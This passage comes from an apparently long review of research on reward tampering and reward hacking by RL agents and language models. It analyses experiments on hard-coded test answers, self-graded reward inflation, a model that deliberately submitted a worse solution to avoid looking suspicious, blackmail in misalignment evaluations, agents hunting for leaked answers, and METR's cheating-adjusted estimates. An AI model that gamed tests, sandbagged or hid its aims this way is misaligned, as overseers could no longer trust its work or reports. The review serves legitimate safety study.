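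| Model | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, after training | LeetCode, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 17% | 10% |

These percentages are shares of the programs that passed the visible tests. In one case, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned 6 and 14 for the two lists in the visible tests and 0 for any other list. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward, since hard-coding answers is different from replacing a checking function.

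The rates could also rise without any additional cheating if training on number puzzles makes the model worse at programming. Suppose 4 hard-coded and 96 honest programs pass the visible tests before training. If 4 hard-coded programs but only 6 honest ones pass afterwards, the rate goes from 4% to 40%. The number of honest programs that passed at each stage would help show whether this happened.

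In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) looked for wider effects in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, using a prompt that hinted at exploits such as hard-coding the expected answers or ending the program before any test ran. The second exploit is closer to tampering because it stops the reward function from evaluating the code. The models reached a hacking rate of about 100%, but a correct program could not pass the incorrect tests, so the models had no honest way to earn the same reward.

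The researchers then measured misbehaviour in unrelated situations, such as ones where the model could blackmail someone to stop a system that monitors AI from being introduced, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to hack, but did not rise in models that never learned to. None of the evaluations let the model alter its own reward, so they don't show whether it would have done so.

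A training prompt that described hacking as acceptable kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that hadn't learned to hack. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach models that hacking was acceptable before they learned to hack, using about 56,000 artificial documents. These models spoke more favourably about hacking, but after learning to do it they were more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with average misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The prompt's benefit may also depend on the model or setting, since Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

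## Letting a language model grade itself

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) asked language models to grade their own answers and, in one version of the experiment, used the grade as the reward. A model in that version could get full reward simply by giving itself the highest grade. It did not first have to discover that tampering earns reward, as a model that rewrites its test file does.

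### When claiming reward beats earning it

Africa and Ting model the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees observations instead of the full state. An action a in state s leads to a new state s′ and an observation o. The observed reward R̃(o) depends only on the observation, while the true reward R*(s) depends on the state. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

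Task actions affect the observation only by changing the state. The tamper action, a_w, also affects it directly. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the argument needs three conditions:

- The tamper action gives an expected observed reward of 1, whatever state it leads to.
- No task action gives an expected observed reward above some limit r_task, which is less than 1.
- The tamper action is available in every state.

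Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For every task action a, Africa and Ting prove that

Q(s, a_w) − Q(s, a) ≥ 1 − r_task > 0.

For example, if r_task = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, an agent that always tampers earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that does the task once and tampers from then on earns at most 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. The difference is 0.4, or 1 − r_task. An agent that always does the task earns at most 6.

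The conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions, which assume a tamper action that always gives the maximum reward and never stops working. They don't cover a tamper action that sometimes fails or that a supervisor notices and disables.

A language model's action is a pair (y, g), where y is its answer and g is the grade from 0 to 1 that it gives that answer. The observed reward is g, so if an honest grade would be below 1, the model gets more reward by outputting 1.

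However, the model doesn't have to give up the task to inflate its grade. A good answer with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1. In REALab, by contrast, an agent spent time on the blocks that it could have spent collecting apples. The theory therefore predicts inflated grades but not worse answers. It also predicts no advantage for inflation once a model does the task perfectly, because the honest grade is then already 1.

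### Three ways to use the grade

Africa and Ting compared three arms:

| Arm | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | external score |
| Honest | yes | external score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade arms use the same prompts, in which the model answers and then grades its answer. The name "Honest" describes the setup rather than the model's grading, because nothing in the Honest arm rewards the model for grading accurately.

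The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and compared each reward with a running average.

Grade inflation here is the average grade minus the average accuracy, so it is undefined for Control, which has no grades. In Selfgrade, inflation was substantial on all three tasks and reached 0.41 on summarisation. In Honest, it stayed between −0.02 and +0.03.

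Llama's summarisation run is the clearest example. In Selfgrade, its reward rose to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy levelled off at around 0.5. For Control and Honest, Africa and Ting plot accuracy over training and report that reward tracked it. It had to, because the reward in both arms is the external score. The informative comparison is between the grades in Honest and those in Selfgrade.

Inflation on summarisation was two to three times as high as on arithmetic, which Africa and Ting attribute to the ambiguity of summaries. The difference could also reflect how much inflation each task allows, since no grade can exceed 1 and inflation therefore can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that always claims 1 has an inflation of 0.5 if half its answers are right and 0.15 if 85% are. The paper also doesn't specify how summaries were scored. If even good summaries rarely score close to 1, a generous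 grade will look inflated even when it is partly deserved.

Llama inflated its grades earlier and more strongly than Mistral, and Africa and Ting count this as support for their prediction that the problem grows with scale. But the comparison provides almost no evidence about scale, because the two models have 8 and 7 billion parameters and come from different companies.

### Could the models simply be bad at grading?

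In the Honest arm, the same models with the same grading prompt did not inflate their grades. If they inflated their grades elsewhere only because they overrate their work, with no influence from the reward, they should have done so in the Honest arm too.

The near-zero inflation in the Honest arm is surprising, though, because the reward for a given answer is the same whatever grade the model gives it. Training therefore doesn't directly push the grades up or down, and their accuracy depends largely on how well the model could judge itself at the start.

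Other models judge their own answers much less accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so the model gained nothing by overstating its confidence. After training, it got 63% of answers right, but its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37. A model with the same accuracy would get that error by claiming complete confidence in every answer. This overconfidence was close to the 0.41 in Africa and Ting's Selfgrade arm.

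This leaves the contrast between Honest and Selfgrade intact and shows why it is necessary. An experimenter who ran only Selfgrade could easily mistake ordinary overconfidence for an effect of the reward.

The two arms should also differ in accuracy, because Honest models train on the external score and their answers should improve. Suppose models in both arms give an average grade of 0.8, but accuracy rises to 0.8 in Honest and stays at 0.5 in Selfgrade. Inflation would be 0 in Honest and 0.3 in Selfgrade, even though the average grades were identical. This difference in accuracy is unlikely to fully explain Llama's summarisation result, because its reward rose to nearly 1.0. A cleaner test would have each model grade the same fixed set of answers before and after training.

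Average inflation can also hide poor judgement. A model that gets half its answers right and grades each one 1 or 0 by coin toss has zero inflation on average, even though its grades contain no information about which answers are right.

Damani and colleagues' method suggests a useful fourth arm. They reward a model for the correctness of its answer and subtract the squared error of its stated confidence:

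reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, claiming a confidence of 1 gives an average reward of 0, while claiming 0.5 gives 0.25. Training with this reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding an arm with this reward to Africa and Ting's experiment would show how accurately the models can grade when they are rewarded for accuracy. But this arm would need the correct answers, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models can hack some rewards of this general kind too.

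### Strategy or reinforcement of high numbers

Even if the reward caused the inflation, the models may not have learned a strategy. A strategic model would inflate its grades because it had learned that they determine its reward, but REINFORCE would also produce inflation in a model that had not learned this.

Suppose the running average of the reward is 0.7. A grade of 1.0 is 0.3 above it, so the update makes that grade more likely. A grade of 0.5 is 0.2 below it and becomes less likely. After enough rounds, the model routinely gives high grades. A program that ignored the question and picked a number at random would also learn to give high grades from these updates.

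Both explanations predict inflation in Selfgrade and none in Honest, so neither comparison arm can separate them. Africa and Ting's claim that control of the reward caused the inflation is well supported. But as in the tomato garden, the behaviour isn't evidence that the models understood what they were doing.

The same update also changes the answers. Africa and Ting combined the probabilities of the answer and the grade when they updated the model, so a high grade reinforces whatever answer came before it. If a model initially grades its correct answers higher than its wrong ones, it can learn the task from self-grading for a while. This may be why Mistral-7B learned arithmetic while inflating its grades. Once every grade is 1, the running average is also 1, and the model learns nothing more from the reward.

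An experimenter could test whether a model has learned a strategy by changing what it is told about the reward, for example by stating in the prompt that low grades now earn more. A model that raises its grades to get more reward should switch to low grades immediately, while a model with a habit of writing high numbers should need further training to switch. This assumes that the model treats the prompt as true.

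*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) develops a method based on the same idea of giving models contrasting beliefs. It cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that always sat at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. High grades and high reward coincide just as reliably in Selfgrade, so an observer can't tell which the model has learned to pursue.

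### What the experiment gains by handing over the reward

*Satisfied, Not Solving* observes that in most experiments of this kind, exploiting the reward channel is the best policy for the reward in use, so the open question is whether agents find it. In Selfgrade they can hardly miss it, because the model has to produce a grade in every round and some grades will be higher than others. Poor exploration therefore could not explain a failure to tamper, though it could for most of the models in Countdown-Code. The design also takes little compute, since each run fits on a single graphics processor.

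When a model grades itself, the experiment no longer tests whether the model would seek control of its reward, because the designer hands over that control and asks the model to use it. One can still classify an inflated grade as input tampering, because the reward function uses the grade as a measurement of the answer's quality and the measurement is false. But the model doesn't bypass any protection, and it has no other way to earn reward.

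The design therefore leaves out the choice between the task and tampering that makes REALab and the rocks-and-diamonds world informative. A mixed reward, such as 80% external score and 20% self-grade, could restore that choice if the model also had to use part of a limited number of words to justify its grade. Justifying an inflated grade would then leave fewer words for the task. Africa and Ting describe grade inflation as structurally simple and suggest studying more complex tampering by models that act as agents.

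### Training the answers but not the verdict

No other team appears to have repeated the three arms. Two later studies also reward a model according to its own judgement, but they train only its answers. The model can't directly learn to write a higher grade, so it can raise its reward only by giving answers that it grades highly.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. After each solution, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with a reward based on the correct answers. This supports the more optimistic view in *RLSR* (2025) that models can judge themselves usefully because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

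When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. An experimenter who stopped at the peak would have concluded that self-evaluation was safe. Africa and Ting's runs lasted only 500 rounds, so their accuracy results may also depend on when they stopped.

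Averaging the verdicts of four models didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the correct answer for 10% of the problems did, and 1% was nearly enough. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these cases anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the reward, while a judge that sees the correct answer and lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.001 subtracts about 6.8, which cancels roughly 70 such gains.

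Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a model's grades for its own work became inflated without the initial improvement. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each maths problem and judged them. Training then made the answers it accepted more likely than those it rejected. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

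Zhou also ran controls that Africa and Ting lack. An unchanged copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after (on a smaller set of 128 problems), so the answers themselves had become more convincing. Rewarding exact matches with the correct answer produced no inflation, so the training method alone wasn't responsible.

These maths problems have unambiguous answers, which suggests that inflation doesn't require an ambiguous task. In Zhou's experiments, inflation depended much more on the model's accuracy. When the model could reason at length and got most answers right, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 0.09.

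The effect was also much weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which judged its own maths answers strictly and initially accepted only 13% of the wrong ones. The same model strongly inflated its grades in Africa and Ting's experiment. The tasks differ, but one likely reason is that strict judgement protects a model only while training doesn't change that judgement, and training in Selfgrade rewards the model for becoming lenient.

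With Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

Zhou's remedy was to have the judge write its own solution before comparing it with the answer. On the inflated answers, a judge told to recompute the result still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, while a judge that had to write its own solution first accepted 1.2%. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. It would not help in Selfgrade, where a model can write the right solution and still give itself a 1.

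A designer can also limit how much reward a model can gain by judging its own work favourably. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a coding model's own judgement only to rank solutions that have already passed the tests. Late in training, the model's judgement agreed somewhat less with an outside judge's, but a biased ranking can only favour one passing solution over another.

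## Judging what a result says about the theory

When an experimenter reports that a trained agent tampered with its reward, a reader might draw any of four conclusions, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Agents can tamper in this environment.
2. This training method leads agents to tamper.
3. The trained agent pursues reward as a goal.
4. More capable systems will tamper without prompting.

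A single episode can show that tampering is possible if the agent changed the reward process and the observed reward then differed from the true reward. The agent's reasons don't matter, because even accidentally knocking over a block that is part of the reward process shows that the blocks are unprotected.

An experimenter needs repeated runs and a no-tampering baseline to attribute tampering to a training method. The standard agent's 78% tampering rate on Unlock Door is informative because the baseline agent's rate was 6%. It also helps to check whether tampering was the best policy, as Metoyer did in MiniGrid, because an agent that has failed to learn may tamper for no gain. Even then, the result covers only the tasks and settings tested.

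Testing a claim about an agent's goal requires a situation where reward is separated from whatever accompanied it in training. If an agent always got its reward from two blocks, it may have learned to seek reward or just to grab blocks, and watching it grab blocks can't show which it learned.

A forecast about more capable systems should rest on a comparison of several systems that differ in capability but have similar training, the same access to their reward, and prompts that don't hint at tampering. Wu and Tang's coding experiment comes closest to this. In it, Qwen3-8B tampered slightly less often than the smaller Qwen3-4B, which gives no sign that tampering increases with size, but two models are too few to show a trend.

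Greater capability can also make tampering more or less likely. More capable agents should find tampering easier, but Phi-4-mini stayed honest on the problems it could usually solve. A trend might also not continue. Kumar and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI that runs a company with its owners' approval until it can take control of the automated tools they use to check on it. Measurements taken before that point would look reassuring.

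The forecast that a system will tamper with its reward doesn't depend on the claim that reward is its goal. It could tamper out of habit, which would still be a problem, and a system that does want reward may never tamper if it has no opportunity.

### Whether training makes reward a goal

In the theory of tampering, agents that maximise observed reward have an instrumental reason to tamper. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents in general. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

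In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins then, so training strengthens its tendency to spot rubbish and carry it to the bin. If the robot later learns that the button delivers reward, it has no reason to press the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of reward. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press again, and less rubbish would reach the bin.

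One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making this their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects.

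Some algorithms are also proven to reach the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions that Turner argues don't hold in the real world. Under those conditions, a learning algorithm could make a person cross the world for a highly rewarding drug they had never tried. Real agents don't explore this thoroughly, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

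Turner accepts that AIXI, the idealised agent behind the delusion box, would seize its reward, but considers this irrelevant to the systems people train. In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't learn a model of the world. That scope includes Metoyer's agents and the self-grading models of Africa and Ting, but not REALab's standard agent, which used a form of Q-learning.

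The essay also allows that an agent may press the button by chance early in training, and that training would then strengthen button-pressing. Turner advises keeping the button away until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. Most testbeds instead put the tamper action within reach from the first episode, so an agent learning to stand in a bucket or carry blocks under these conditions is compatible with Turner's account.

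In a comment on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should select for reward-seeking over time. He thought the comparison with humans was weak evidence, because human brains seem to do much more than search for a policy that gets high reward.

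Steve Byrnes defended a weaker claim, that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. If reward and task completion go together in the first examples, the agent may come to want either or both. Richard Ngo agreed that incomplete exploration could leave an agent with some other goal before training ends. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if reward and the overseer's wishes differ only when the AI seizes control of the reward. He found it less plausible if small differences are always present, because the AI can then almost always get slightly more reward by working out what a human will rate highly.

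Jacob Cannell raised a different objection, that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward itself, and would pursue that reward. Turner answered that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before they knew about the brain's reward circuits. An online question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern for the view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

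Much of the disagreement is over how often reward fails to match success at the intended task during training. Suppose a grader makes mistakes on 2% of tasks. On those tasks, an agent that predicts the grader's verdict earns reward and an agent that does what the designer intended doesn't, so training slightly favours the first agent. If the grader never makes mistakes, both agents earn the same reward and training favours neither.

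Language models weaken one of Turner's arguments. The robot in that argument starts without any tendency to think about reward, so training has no such tendency to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in the essay that pretraining changes an agent's starting point in ways still to be analysed.

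### Observations that would favour each side

An experimenter could test an agent that has learned to tamper by changing what controls its reward. In REALab, for example, a lever could control the reward instead of the blocks, with the current reading visible to the agent. If the agent switches to the lever without further training, that favours the view that it pursues reward, whereas if it keeps carrying blocks, that favours Turner's view. The test works only if the agent can detect the change, since otherwise both sides would expect it to carry on as before.

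Another experiment would reverse the usual order of training. The agent would first learn the task with a reward it can't alter. The experimenter would then add a tamper action and make sure the agent can predict its effect. Turner's account implies that the agent should rarely use this action. To test Finnveden's argument as well, the experimenter could train half the agents with an accurate reward and half with one that has frequent small errors. If the agents trained with errors tamper more, even though no error involved tampering, this would suggest that imperfect rewards teach agents to pursue reward.

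The closest evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved partway through training. The training was for capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One version of the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

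The model then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint sided with the grader in 87% of cases under one set of documents and 91% under the other. The early checkpoint did so in 40% and 76% of cases, respectively, largely because it tended to keep its promise regardless of the documents' content.

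Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations, in which the documents described style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the models became more likely to choose the grader's preferred style as training went on. When the documents described conflicting preferences from two other authorities, the models' sensitivity to those preferences changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply became more responsive to any stated preference.

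These results support the claim about goals better than a tampering rate does, because the researchers changed what the model believed about reward and kept the task the same. They also fit poorly with Turner's account, since the late checkpoint changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed. But none of the model's options let it take control of its reward, and a model might do whatever it thinks a grader wants without tampering with the grader.

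Turner's claim is about agents that value reward for its own sake, but Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pleases the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In a follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the researchers acknowledge that their results fit both kinds of model. To tell the two apart, they suggest changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its long-term goals. A model that pleases graders only to protect those goals should stop once it believes the grader can't affect them.

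Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as a desire for reward itself.

Fine-tuning on documents might change more than the intended belief, and the researchers never broadly compared the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated prompts. In a separate trial, they taught Kimi K2.5 that developers would erase some of its knowledge if it scored too well on a benchmark. The model sometimes concluded that the developers had already done this, and it did badly on purpose because it believed it was no longer capable of doing well.

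### Easy access, unclear purposes and weak agents

If an agent can easily tamper with its reward in a testbed, the tampering rate there is a poor guide to the rate in other environments. Kumar and colleagues note, for instance, that designers often keep a robot's work area physically separate from the machines that calculate its rewards. Easy access does little to distort a comparison of two training methods, though, because both agents have it.

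They also point out that the kinds of tampering that gain an agent the most tend to be easier for a designer to prevent. Permanently replacing a user-rating system with one that always gives top marks would be very attractive to an agent that plans for reward, but a designer can anticipate and block it. Gradually steering a user's attention to raise the average rating gains the agent less but is harder to rule out. An unguarded switch that gives a huge reward forever makes tampering both easy and very rewarding, a combination that may be rare in real systems.

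Experimenters also often count any change to the reward process as tampering, whatever its purpose. REALab acknowledges that its measure of corruption has this limit. The same problem arises in code. For example, a programmer who renames a function may have to update its test, and a measure that compares files would count that update as tampering. Countdown-Code avoids some of these cases by counting an attempt as tampering only if the answer is wrong.

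An experimenter with a no-tampering baseline can estimate how many edits the incentive causes without judging each edit, but can't tell which ones it caused.

A model's written reasoning can reveal its purpose in a particular case. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But models' reasoning often doesn't correspond neatly to what they do. They can also act on their beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so a model that never mentions reward may still be seeking it.

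Anyone who claims that an agent wants reward has to rule out accidental edits. Purpose matters less for securing a system, which requires preventing accidental edits as well as deliberate ones.

An experiment in which no agent tampers is often even harder to interpret. If agents tampered in 3% of episodes, an experimenter who watched 100 episodes would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no tampering. Even a rate that low could matter a great deal in training, because a million episodes would include about 30,000 examples of successful tampering to learn from.

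The agent may also be too weak to find the exploit. Several models in Countdown-Code learned to tamper only after imitating data that included a few examples of cheating, so their honesty without those examples was poor evidence that they preferred honest work. An experimenter can check for this by asking the agent to tamper, or showing it how, and seeing whether it can.

Sometimes the training method gives the agent little reason to tamper. In theory, the imitation agent in REALab could have fixed its register at a constant value, so that the expert seemed to repeat one action and became trivially easy to copy. Kumar and colleagues saw no such tampering, but they doubt that this form of learning would encourage it. The result therefore provides little evidence about agents that learn from reward.

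Stronger models can produce misleading results for the opposite reason. Some of the models Højmark and colleagues examined recognised the conflict between the grader and another authority as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict as a test and then submitted code in the style that users preferred. An experimenter who looked only at the code might conclude that the model doesn't care about graders, when it may have been trying to satisfy whoever was running the test.

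### What coding agents do in ordinary environments

Developers now train coding agents on many software projects, most of which were not designed to test for tampering. Tampering may be rarer there than in a testbed, but a case found there is more relevant to real systems because no experimenter planted the exploit.

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of task at once. In one environment, CodeWorld, the agent has to add features to existing software. In one early run, the agent found a copy of the finished code in 12.33% of all attempts, for example in leftover build files or a software cache. These cases made up 42.84% of the attempts that earned any reward. So at most about 29% of attempts earned reward, and at most about 16% earned it without copying.

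This is reward gaming, not reward tampering. The agent left the tests alone, and they correctly showed that the submitted code worked. The agent got a high score because the reward function doesn't check where the code came from.

Zhang and colleagues removed the leaked copies. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals before scoring, so an agent could no longer raise its reward by editing them. They don't report how often agents attempted edits, although developers who restore test files this way could easily record it. Since the edits no longer raise the reward, the rate of attempts would show how often agents change tests out of habit or for legitimate reasons, the baseline that most coding experiments lack.

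The same project shows how an agent can get undeserved reward without tampering with the grader. In a set of office tasks, another language model helped judge the agent's work. One attempt got full reward even though the software had rejected 90 malformed commands over 144 turns. Two training steps later, the software was rejecting commands on 94.3% of turns, and the agent's reward collapsed soon afterwards. Zhang and colleagues blame lenient grading.

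In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) looked for similar behaviour in nine models after training. Each model made three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks drawn from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui blocked network access and removed later versions of the code, so no copy of the fix was available. The models could read files but not change them, which also ruled out tampering.

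Nearly every model still searched for the answer, most often on the harder tasks. They looked for later versions of the project, then for deleted versions in the raw storage of Git (the program that records a project's history), and finally across the whole disk. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere, then kept looking. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui flagged on only one task, for inspecting installed software packages while it worked on a build failure. Gui considers this ordinary engineering.

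Other flagged behaviour may be just as innocent. One task was to include missing header files in a program, and Gui counted a model's listing of system directories in the most serious category. An engineer might well list the same directories to see which headers were installed.

Gui believes that the models learned to search by training in environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible because the CodeWorld figures show that a leak can supply a large share of an agent's reward. But Gui had no access to the models' training and couldn't test the explanation. A researcher could test it by training copies of one model in leaky and sealed environments, then counting how often each copy searches a sealed project.

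Such an experiment could show where the behaviour comes from without settling the dispute about goals. An agent that habitually searches would look for the answer even where none exists, but so would an agent that wants reward and can't be sure the designers removed every copy.

### How a scoring rule changed METR's estimate

METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, faced the labelling problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person takes. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

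METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
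| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the same attempts as successes makes the estimate at least 24 times as long. METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities.

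Scoring the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be wrong for some of them. Scoring them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Discarding them also affects the result, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

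The success rate in a tampering experiment can depend on how the experimenter counts attempts that involve tampering. Suppose an agent completes the task honestly in 40 of 100 attempts, fails honestly in 20 and tampers in 40. Its success rate is 40% if tampering counts as failure, 67% if the experimenter drops those attempts and 80% if tampering counts as success. Publishing all three counts would let readers apply the rule that suits their question and see how often the agent tampered.

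METR believes that how often a model cheats can depend on the prompt and the exact wording of the task, as well as on the model's own tendencies. Two experimenters using the same model and scoring rule could therefore report different tampering rates because one of them told the model to leave the tests alone.
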